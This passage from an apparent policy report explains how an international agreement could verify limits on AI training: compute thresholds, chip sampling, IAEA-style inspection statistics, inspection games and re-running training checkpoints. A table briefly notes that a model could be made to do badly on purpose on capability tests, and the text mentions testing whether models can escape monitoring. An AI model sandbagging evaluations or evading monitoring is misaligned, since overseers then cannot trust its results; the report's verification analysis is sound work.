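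The other method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40 percent utilisation, 16,000 of them would take about 70 days to complete a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

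An inspector can check the two results against each other, because the model formula relies on the developer's records and the chip formula on the data centre's. Utilisation is the hardest of these quantities to observe from outside. An inspector who distrusts the developer's figure can set U to 1, which gives the most computation the chips could have done. If the figures for chips, times and peak speed are correct, a rule based on this maximum would miss no violation. But it would raise many false alarms, since at 40 percent utilisation any run above 40 percent of the limit would look like a possible breach.

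A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. An inspector who knows which chips were used and for how long, but not the format, could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, and by more on some newer chips. Counting every operation equally also gives a developer near the limit a reason to use 16-bit numbers, because a 16-bit operation is more precise than an 8-bit one but counts the same.

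### What belongs in the total

Developers rarely produce a model in a single run. They train it on a large body of text, which they call pre-training, and then adjust it in further stages, often with data that other models have generated. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions:

| Activity | Counts towards the total? |
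|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
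| Safety tests and other diagnostics | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through lessons learnt by humans | No |

Discarded samples count toward the total because the developer needed them to find the good ones. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The same reasoning should apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The Commission has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but a treaty should have one because the attempts can use a lot of computation.

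The exception for teachers is a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). A student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might get most of its ability from a teacher trained with 8 × 10²⁵, yet only the student's own training would count. The gap matters less in an agreement that covers every training run, since the developer would have to declare the teacher as well. It would still matter if the teacher was trained in a country outside the agreement or before the agreement took effect.

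The exception for research also assumes that humans are the ones who learn from the experiments. It is unclear whether the exception applies when AI agents design the experiments and use the results to train their successor.

Merging several models into one raises a question that the guidance leaves open, and an attempt to write the rule as a specification brings it out. Let S(m) be the set of training steps whose resulting weights went into model m, and let c(s) be the computation used in step s. Leaving synthetic data aside, the total is

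C(m) = sum of c(s) over every step s in S(m)

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions with 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, and merges them. Since a set contains each step only once, this definition gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the two versions' totals counts the base model's training twice and gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission requires developers to include the computation behind merged weights but does not say which sum to use, and the two totals fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

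This definition can be used to prove that a developer gains nothing by splitting a run. If the developer stops a run s halfway and later continues from the saved weights, both halves belong to S(m), and their computation adds up to the original c(s). But the proof assumes that the inspector knows where the second half started. A developer can therefore evade the rule by hiding the first half and presenting the saved weights as a random starting point.

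A different company may also continue the training. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. In an agreement between rival states, this rule alone would be too lenient, because five companies could each add 30 percent of the original amount, bringing the total to 2.5 times the original, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

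Even an honest developer will only have an approximate count of the computation used. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, so a report of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could describe a run that took 1.29 × 10²⁵. With that margin, an inspector could be sure that a run was under 10²⁵ only if the developer reported less than about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and sure that it was over 10²⁵ only if the developer reported more than about 1.4 × 10²⁵. A treaty would need to specify how to handle reports between those two figures, much as the "whoops" clause dealt with nuclear tests slightly over 150 kilotons.

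### Thresholds in Europe and in MIRI's draft treaty

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is well over this threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts.

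A model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer can contest this but must supply the evidence, and safety measures are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The guidance on counting computation is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

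EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* attributes the amendments to problems in carrying out the Act, such as missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

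In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter rule. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the proposed maximum, and training two later models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the maximum, respectively.

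Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think that setting it too high could lead to human extinction, while setting it too low would only prevent the development of some useful AI. A government that doubts the danger will weigh those outcomes differently.

The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 15 days to perform 10²². The chip limit therefore makes it very hard to break the ban secretly with a single permitted cluster, but it doesn't make it very hard to carry out an unapproved run in the monitored range.

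### How long a threshold lasts

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that a high threshold can miss leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were more capable than any before them, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the recent gains mainly to better algorithms.

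According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

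Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation that a given level of capability requires. They assumed that a model's capability score, Q, depends on its training computation, F, as follows:

Q = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Llama models, which were used because models within a family share a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year. For Q to stay the same while b rises by 0.297, k ln F must fall by 0.297, so F falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

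At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10²³ in two years. But the three Llama families gave very different values of k, and the answer is sensitive to k:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² |

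The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to a factor of 50, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had earlier found slower progress on a narrower task. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, which is still enough to make a fixed threshold obsolete within a decade.

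*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation, because trailing developers with unmonitored chips might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov also pointed out that the figures do not show how much computation dangerous capabilities require, which is what matters. Models below 10²⁶ may also be far above 10²⁵, so Kaplan's figures are stronger evidence against the Californian threshold than against the European or MIRI ones.

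Supporters of compute thresholds accept that computation is an imperfect proxy. The Commission uses the amount of computation as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and officials can then add or remove models. This works when a regulator can demand test results from a company. An agreement between rivals is likely to give inspectors less access, so they may never examine a model that falls below the threshold.

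Supporters can also reply that governments can lower the threshold, as Anthropic now recommends and MIRI's draft allows. But a lower threshold would cover more harmless work, since the Commission's examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP include ones that play chess or forecast the weather. At some point, inspectors would also be unable to find the computers capable of reaching the threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, in two years the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could train a model to match today's 10²⁵-FLOP model in about 13 months.

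That calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that new algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little at small scale. In his invented example, a technique makes training 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. A secret project with few chips would then gain less from published research than the leading companies do. Ho and colleagues had too little data to measure this effect.

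The supporters' best argument is that outsiders can check a limit on computation, because large training runs need many chips. This is true of runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and probably at 10²⁴, but it becomes less true each time governments lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect this, so their agreement also restricts research into algorithms. Without that restriction, a compute limit would probably give a few years of protection, during which governments would have to agree on something else.

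### Other things an agreement could limit

Each of the main alternatives is better than training computation in some respects:

| What the agreement limits | Can inspectors measure it? | How could a state avoid the limit? | How close is it to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Fairly well for large runs | Hide or split runs, or use better algorithms | Moderately close, and less so each year |
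| Chips outside monitored sites | Well, once they find the chips | Hide chips or spread them over many sites | Distant |
| Results on capability tests | Only with access to the model | Make the model do badly on purpose | Closest |
| Pre-training loss | Only with access to the model | Improve the model in later training | Moderately close |
| Computation used for research | Poorly | Describe research as ordinary work | Close to the speed of progress |

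Inspectors can count chips without learning anything about a developer's models, which makes the chip limit the least intrusive of these rules. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so a low limit burdens a lot of harmless activity. The limit also needs a conversion table, because the number of chips equivalent to 16 H100s falls each time a manufacturer releases a faster one. And a state could try to evade the limit by putting 16 chips in each of 100 buildings and connecting them, although training across slow connections is less efficient.

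Capability tests measure what governments worry about, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But these tests can only prove that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, argued in a call for research proposals that such tests were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises a related problem. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stay below some level, and a test that the model does well on cannot show this. The discussion of rules about behaviour covers whether anyone could prove such a limit.

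A government might instead want to limit how fast capabilities grow. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress and tried to use test scores to detect when it doubled in speed. When progress sped up for all models and the scores were moderately noisy, their method detected the change within two or three months. But it also signalled an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. They recommend using it only to decide what to investigate, and an accusation against another state would need much better evidence.

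Pre-training loss, a newer candidate, measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so a lower loss means a better model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on loss levels that none would go below until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, which removes the main objection to counting FLOP.

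But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's evidence for this. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, numbered 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The index scores came from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align.

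Limiting research computation would address the cause of the efficiency gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If AI made a laboratory's labour four times as productive while its research computation stayed fixed, progress would be only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. After accounting for growth in research computation, Karthik Tadepalli puts the share below half and concludes that a limit on this computation would be effective.

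Measuring research computation is much harder. A laboratory's experiments consist of many small jobs, and an inspector who sees one of them may be unable to tell whether it tests a new algorithm or trains a customer's product. The difference lies in the job's purpose, just as chlorine in a factory may be meant for weapons or for ordinary products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computation among different uses. These reports would help the public, but a rival government would want to know who had sorted the jobs into categories. A simpler rule would allow only inference, not training, on certain chips, and inspectors can check compliance by re-running samples of the work.

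None of these measures could replace the others. Scher and colleagues combine limits on training, chips and research. Anthropic favours a mixture of capability tests, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to its own development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. This approach measures the danger more directly than counting FLOP does, but it requires the kind of access that the United States and China would be most reluctant to give each other.

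### Who would choose the number

Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and can add other measures to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The drafters want few decision-makers so that the council can change the rules quickly. But if both countries have to agree to a lower threshold, either can keep the old one by doing nothing. An old number can stay in use for a long time, as the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium has.

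The negotiators could instead agree on a schedule, such as halving the threshold every six months unless the council votes to stop. This rate would match the fourfold yearly gain at the low end of the Llama estimates. A government that wanted to keep the old threshold would then have to persuade the other side.

Any revision also depends on knowing how efficient training has become, and AI companies usually keep this secret. Outsiders overestimated the computation used to train Claude until Anthropic corrected them. A government has even more reason for secrecy, because equal limits on computation favour the country with better algorithms. If one country needs only a third as much computation as its rival for the same result, a shared limit of 10²⁴ FLOP lets it build a model that the rival would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match. Admitting this advantage would invite demands for a lower limit,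 and inspectors could miss it even if they counted every chip and hour correctly.

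## How much to inspect

A large AI data centre can hold 100,000 chips, far too many for inspectors to examine every month. They have to check a sample and accept some chance of missing a violation. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of plutonium, and the IAEA has a formula for how many to check.

### The chance of finding a falsified item

Suppose a host declares N items and has falsified r of them. An inspector picks n at random and can always tell a falsified item from a genuine one. Write C(N, n) for the number of different groups of n items that one can pick from N. The inspector misses the violation only by picking a group that is entirely genuine, and there are C(N − r, n) of those. Every group is equally likely, so the detection probability is

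1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

If two of ten items are falsified, an inspector who checks three at random could pick any of 120 groups. Of these, 56 contain only genuine items, so the detection probability is 64/120, or 53 percent.

To plan a visit, the inspector has to work backwards from β, the accepted chance of a miss, to n. It helps to treat the n checked items as fixed and ask where the falsified ones are. The first is among the unchecked items with probability (N − n)/N. If it is, the second is there too with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower, and the probabilities keep falling for the rest. The chance that all r escape is therefore at most (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β gives

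n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

The IAEA rounds the answer up to a whole number. The formula never gives too few checks, because the real chance of a miss is never above the bound. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it gives at most three too many in any case relevant to nuclear inspections.

### Plutonium in cans

The IAEA calculates r from its significant quantity, the contested figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state would have to empty four cans to obtain 8 kilograms, so r is 4. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists low, medium and high levels of checking, with detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent. To reach these levels in this store, inspectors would have to check 28, 80 and 219 cans.

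The state could instead remove 32 grams from each of 250 cans, which also yields 8 kilograms. A random sample of five cans would then have a 97 percent chance of including a short one, but the inspector would have to notice that 1.6 percent of its contents was missing. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, using cruder measurements to look for empty cans and the most precise ones on a small number of cans.

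Inspectors also have to visit often enough to detect losses promptly. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. In 1977, its expert advisers proposed provisional numerical guidelines, including a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false alarm rate under 5 percent.

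In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) objects that detection within one month is too slow. The IAEA itself estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and Cochran calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that even a month would be too short for diplomats to stop a state that had already begun.

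### When the error is larger than a bomb

Counting cans does not work in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, because the material is moving through pipes and tanks. Inspectors there draw up a balance:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Even when no material is missing, MUF is rarely exactly zero, because every term in it contains measurement error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the resulting error in MUF. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645σ. The smallest loss that will set it off with 95 percent probability is another 1.645σ above that, or 3.29σ.

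In 1990 the MIT physicist Marvin Miller applied this formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports the result. With a measurement error of 1 percent and one stocktaking a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. These figures imply a σ of about 75 kilograms and an alarm level of about 123 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

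Japan has repeatedly postponed completing the plant, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), so Miller's figure is still a forecast. But the agency's 2022 glossary gives the same 1 percent error for plutonium reprocessing that Miller used.

The agency responded to this problem by adopting a looser goal based on what instruments could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) complain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the agency lowered the standard to fit the safeguards. Lyman found no mention of the looser goal in the agency's 1991 criteria, and suspected that the agency might have dropped it to hide poor performance.

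More frequent balances would help. If Rokkasho could complete one every week with the same 1 percent error, each would cover about 144 kilograms, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs, and inspectors add seals and cameras where they can.

Lyman describes two cases that show how such accounts perform in practice. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Much of it was probably stuck in the equipment, but instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 percent, an error of some 10 kilograms. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until an advocacy group publicised the discrepancy, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing it. At the Thorp plant in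 England, a pipe leaked solution containing 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Several of the safety indicators were faulty, so the first warning came from the accounting staff, much later than the one-month goal for detecting a loss.

A lower alarm threshold would catch smaller losses but produce more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore the system or switch it off. Lyman argued in 2005 that people had become used to strict airport security after the September 11 attacks and would tolerate more false alarms at plutonium plants. That may be true of the public, but a plant operator has to stop production for each false alarm.

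### Sampling AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) brought this approach to AI. Under the proposal, software built into each chip would, at random moments, save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and record a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, confirming each serial number, reading the recorded hashes and looking for signs of tampering. The developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each copy. Checking the developer's explanation is a separate problem, which involves re-running parts of the training.

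The IAEA formula gives the sample size. The table assumes 100,000 H100 chips and a 5 percent chance of missing the violation. It also shows how much training the misused chips could do in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation:

| Misused chips | Training in 30 days | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 |
| 100 | 10²³ FLOP | 2,950 |
| 10 | 10²² FLOP | 25,900 |

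Inspectors could therefore enforce the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, with a few hundred checks a month. To find an unapproved run just above 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins, they would have to check a quarter of the chips.

Shavit's own formula allows for the possibility that a misused chip has saved nothing. If inspectors take one sample for each period of T days, and the run also lasts T days, the number of chips to check is

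s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired detection probability, H the threshold in FLOP, a the number of FLOP a chip can do in a day, C the number of chips, and f the average number of copies each chip saves per day. A run of H FLOP needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The last bracket is the chance that this chip saved at least one copy during the run, which is 95 percent if each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and the run lasts 30 days. A copy saved before the run passes H is not evidence of a breach, so the run must go on to about 2H for the chance of detection to reach p.

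Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a developer avoid detection. Suppose inspectors check 300 of the 100,000 chips each month. A run on 1,000 chips for one month has a 95 percent chance of discovery. A run on 100 chips for ten months has a 26 percent chance of discovery each month, which also comes to 95 percent over the ten months. Shavit found that stretching a run by up to 100 times reduced the detection probability by less than 5 percent. Spreading the work over more chips doesn't help either. If 10,000 chips each work for three days, only 26 percent of them save a copy, but that leaves about 2,600 incriminating chips, compared with 950 if 1,000 chips work for 30 days.

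Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90 percent chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP training run within a month of its end would require about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks a year each, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

This is encouraging, but lowering the threshold raises the number of checks proportionally. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors. If governments started at 10²⁵ FLOP and lowered the threshold sixfold each year to keep up with better algorithms, they would need more than 8,000 inspectors after two years.

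### What the sample cannot see

All these numbers are valid only if the inventory is complete. If a state keeps 1,000 chips off the list and trains on those, checking all 100,000 declared chips will not detect the training. Shavit proposes that governments track chips from the factory, but companies had already sold hundreds of thousands before 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some listed chips would also be exempt, because the same hardware runs climate models and other non-AI work.

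The chips to inspect must be chosen at random, in a way the host cannot predict. Two governments that distrust each other can do this with commitments. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which chips to check. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The host must then present those chips before it has time to alter them.

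The simple formula also assumes that every misused chip carries a trace that the inspector will recognise. If only half of them do, the inspector needs about twice as many checks, or 600 instead of 300. If a state misuses ten chips and each has a one in four chance of carrying such a trace, even an inspector who checks all 100,000 chips has only a 94 percent chance of detecting the misuse.

A fault can also make a compliant chip fail a check. If this happens in one check in 1,000, an inspector who checks 300 chips has about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm, and one who checks 25,900 should expect about 26. An agreement would need a second, more careful test for any chip that fails the first.

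Later work tries to account for how chips spend their time, as well as sampling them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check parts of the register, for instance by re-running some of the jobs, and the operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring. They think most of the methods they describe still need years of research.

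A register of this kind resembles a plutonium balance and could have the same weakness. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation uses about 720,000 chip-hours, or 1 percent of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 99 percent of its chips' time, including idle hours and failed jobs. Reprocessing plants account for plutonium with about the same accuracy.

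### Inspection as a game

The calculations so far assume a violation, but a government deciding whether to cheat will also consider how likely it is to be caught. Mathematicians study this choice as an inspection game, in which an inspector and a host each choose a strategy. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) explains that the inspector's ideal plan makes the host prefer to obey the rules.

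In this invented example, a higher number is better for the player concerned, and an inspection always discovers a violation:

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Host complies | Host 0, inspector −1 | Host 0, inspector 0 |
| Host violates | Host −6, inspector −3 | Host +4, inspector −10 |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the host is stable, because one side would always gain by switching. If the inspector always inspects, the host will comply, and the inspector would do better to avoid the cost of inspections that find nothing. If the inspector never inspects, the host does better by cheating, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

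The solution is for the inspector to act at random. If the inspector comes with probability p, the host's average result from cheating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, which is zero when p is 40 percent. The host also has to be unpredictable, or the inspector would know whether to come. If the host cheats with probability q, the inspector's average result is −10q without an inspection and −1 − 2q with one, and these are equal when q is one in eight. So if both sides choose at the same time, the host still cheats one time in eight, and the inspector's average result is −1.25.

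The inspector can do better by announcing the policy in advance, an idea that the game theorist Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s. If the inspector makes a binding promise to inspect with probability 41 percent, cheating has a slightly negative average result for the host. The host therefore complies every time, and the inspector's average result improves to −0.41. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections. The promise must be believable, because an inspector who expects the host to comply will be tempted to skip inspections to save money. A treaty can help by fixing the inspection rate and the budget, but the inspector should keep the dates secret.

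More generally, if G is what the host gains from an undetected violation and L is what it loses if caught, cheating does not pay when the detection probability P is high enough:

P > G / (G + L)

With the numbers above, a violation stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 40 percent. If the violation involves 1,000 of 100,000 chips, about 52 checks give that chance, compared with 300 for 95 percent. If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from the violation, any chance above 10 percent is enough to deter it. This is why the IAEA's low level of checking can be reasonable in some places. But nobody can measure G and L for a real government, and the agency's glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

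False alarms weaken deterrence, because the host can suffer the penalty even when it complies. If they occur with probability α and the host loses L each time, P has to exceed (G + αL)/(G + L). For the 8-kilogram theft at Rokkasho, where P is about 6 percent and α is 5 percent, L would have to be nearly 80 times G.

Under a fixed quota of three inspections a year, the host can cheat safely from the end of the third inspection until January. The negotiators of 1963 argued about the number of inspections, but their timing also matters, because the inspector needs to keep one in reserve for as long as possible.

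### What a violation leaves behind

A nuclear violation can leave physical evidence. Since 1995 inspectors have collected particles from surfaces in uranium enrichment plants, and a plant that secretly makes weapons-grade uranium can hardly avoid releasing some. Cochran quotes Miller's judgement that this sampling has become a significant deterrent. Computation leaves no comparable evidence, because a chip overwrites its memory when it starts a new job. An inspector who arrives a month later can learn only what the logging software saved. A host with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat that software, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for physical damage too.

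A balance also cannot show that someone has taken a model, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant reduces its stock by that amount. Shavit notes that people can make such copies undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. The chips that trained the model can then go back to lawful work.

A finished model can be in use the same day, while plutonium still needs days or weeks of work before it can go into a bomb, so inspectors have to detect violations earlier for AI than for plutonium. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to catch a run before it reaches the limit should aim at a fraction of H and sample continuously, but aiming at a tenth of H takes about ten times as many checks.

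Late detection also weakens deterrence. A host that has already copied its model keeps the gain, G, even if inspectors find the violation, and loses only the penalty, F. It will then comply only if P × F is greater than G. If G is greater than F, even certain detection will not deter it.

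## Checking declared AI work by re-running samples and measuring chips

A hash read from a chip shows only which weights the chip once held. An inspector can check the developer's account of how it produced those weights by repeating part of the training on another machine and seeing whether the results match.

### Re-running part of a training run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the program takes the current weights and a batch of data and works out slightly better weights. Let Wₜ be everything the program has in memory after t steps, Bₜ the next batch of data, and F the training program. Then

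Wₜ₊₁ = F(Wₜ, Bₜ)

Any random choices come from a generator that starts from a known number, the seed, so they are repeatable too.

In the run from earlier, 16,000 H100 chips train a model with 405 billion weights for about 70 days. Before the run starts, the developer declares it and sends the inspector hashes of the program, the seed and the data in the order of use. Every hour, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of W, and sends its hash too. A common training method keeps three 32-bit numbers for each weight, so one checkpoint takes about 4.9 terabytes and all 1,680 take about 8 petabytes. That would fill a few hundred large hard drives, a small expense for a company whose chips cost about $500 million.

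The inspector then picks some of the hourly segments at random. The choice must come after the developer has sent the hashes, since a developer who knew it beforehand would need to be honest only about those segments. For each chosen segment, the developer loads the opening checkpoint, the data and the program onto a machine that both sides trust. The machine hashes the files to confirm they are the ones the developer committed to, repeats the hour of training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The inspector sees only whether they match.

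Ten segments are 0.6 percent of the run, but a machine with 160 H100s would need about six weeks to repeat them. If the developer saved a checkpoint every six minutes, the inspector could re-run shorter segments, but the checkpoints would take up ten times as much space.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks the computation in much smaller pieces. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, which AFTUNE divides into blocks. It records the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer hashes of them. When the customer later asks about a block, a sealed-off part of a processor recalculates it and compares the result with the record. The recalculation shows that the record was correct when it was made, which the hashes alone could not show. However, AFTUNE is for companies that buy AI services, and rival states may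 not trust the maker of the processor.

The inspector can calculate how many segments to check with the formula used for plutonium cans. If the developer falsified 17 of the 1,680 segments, checking 272 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsified only one, by switching to weights from an undeclared run, the inspector would have to check 95 percent of the segments to have the same chance of finding it.

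### Why honest runs do not match exactly

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of additions at once. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

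A GPU splits a long sum into pieces, and the order in which it combines them can depend on which piece finishes first, the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling. Changing the order can slightly change how the result is rounded. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so two honest runs produce increasingly different results. When a language model writes text, a rounding difference can also change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different.

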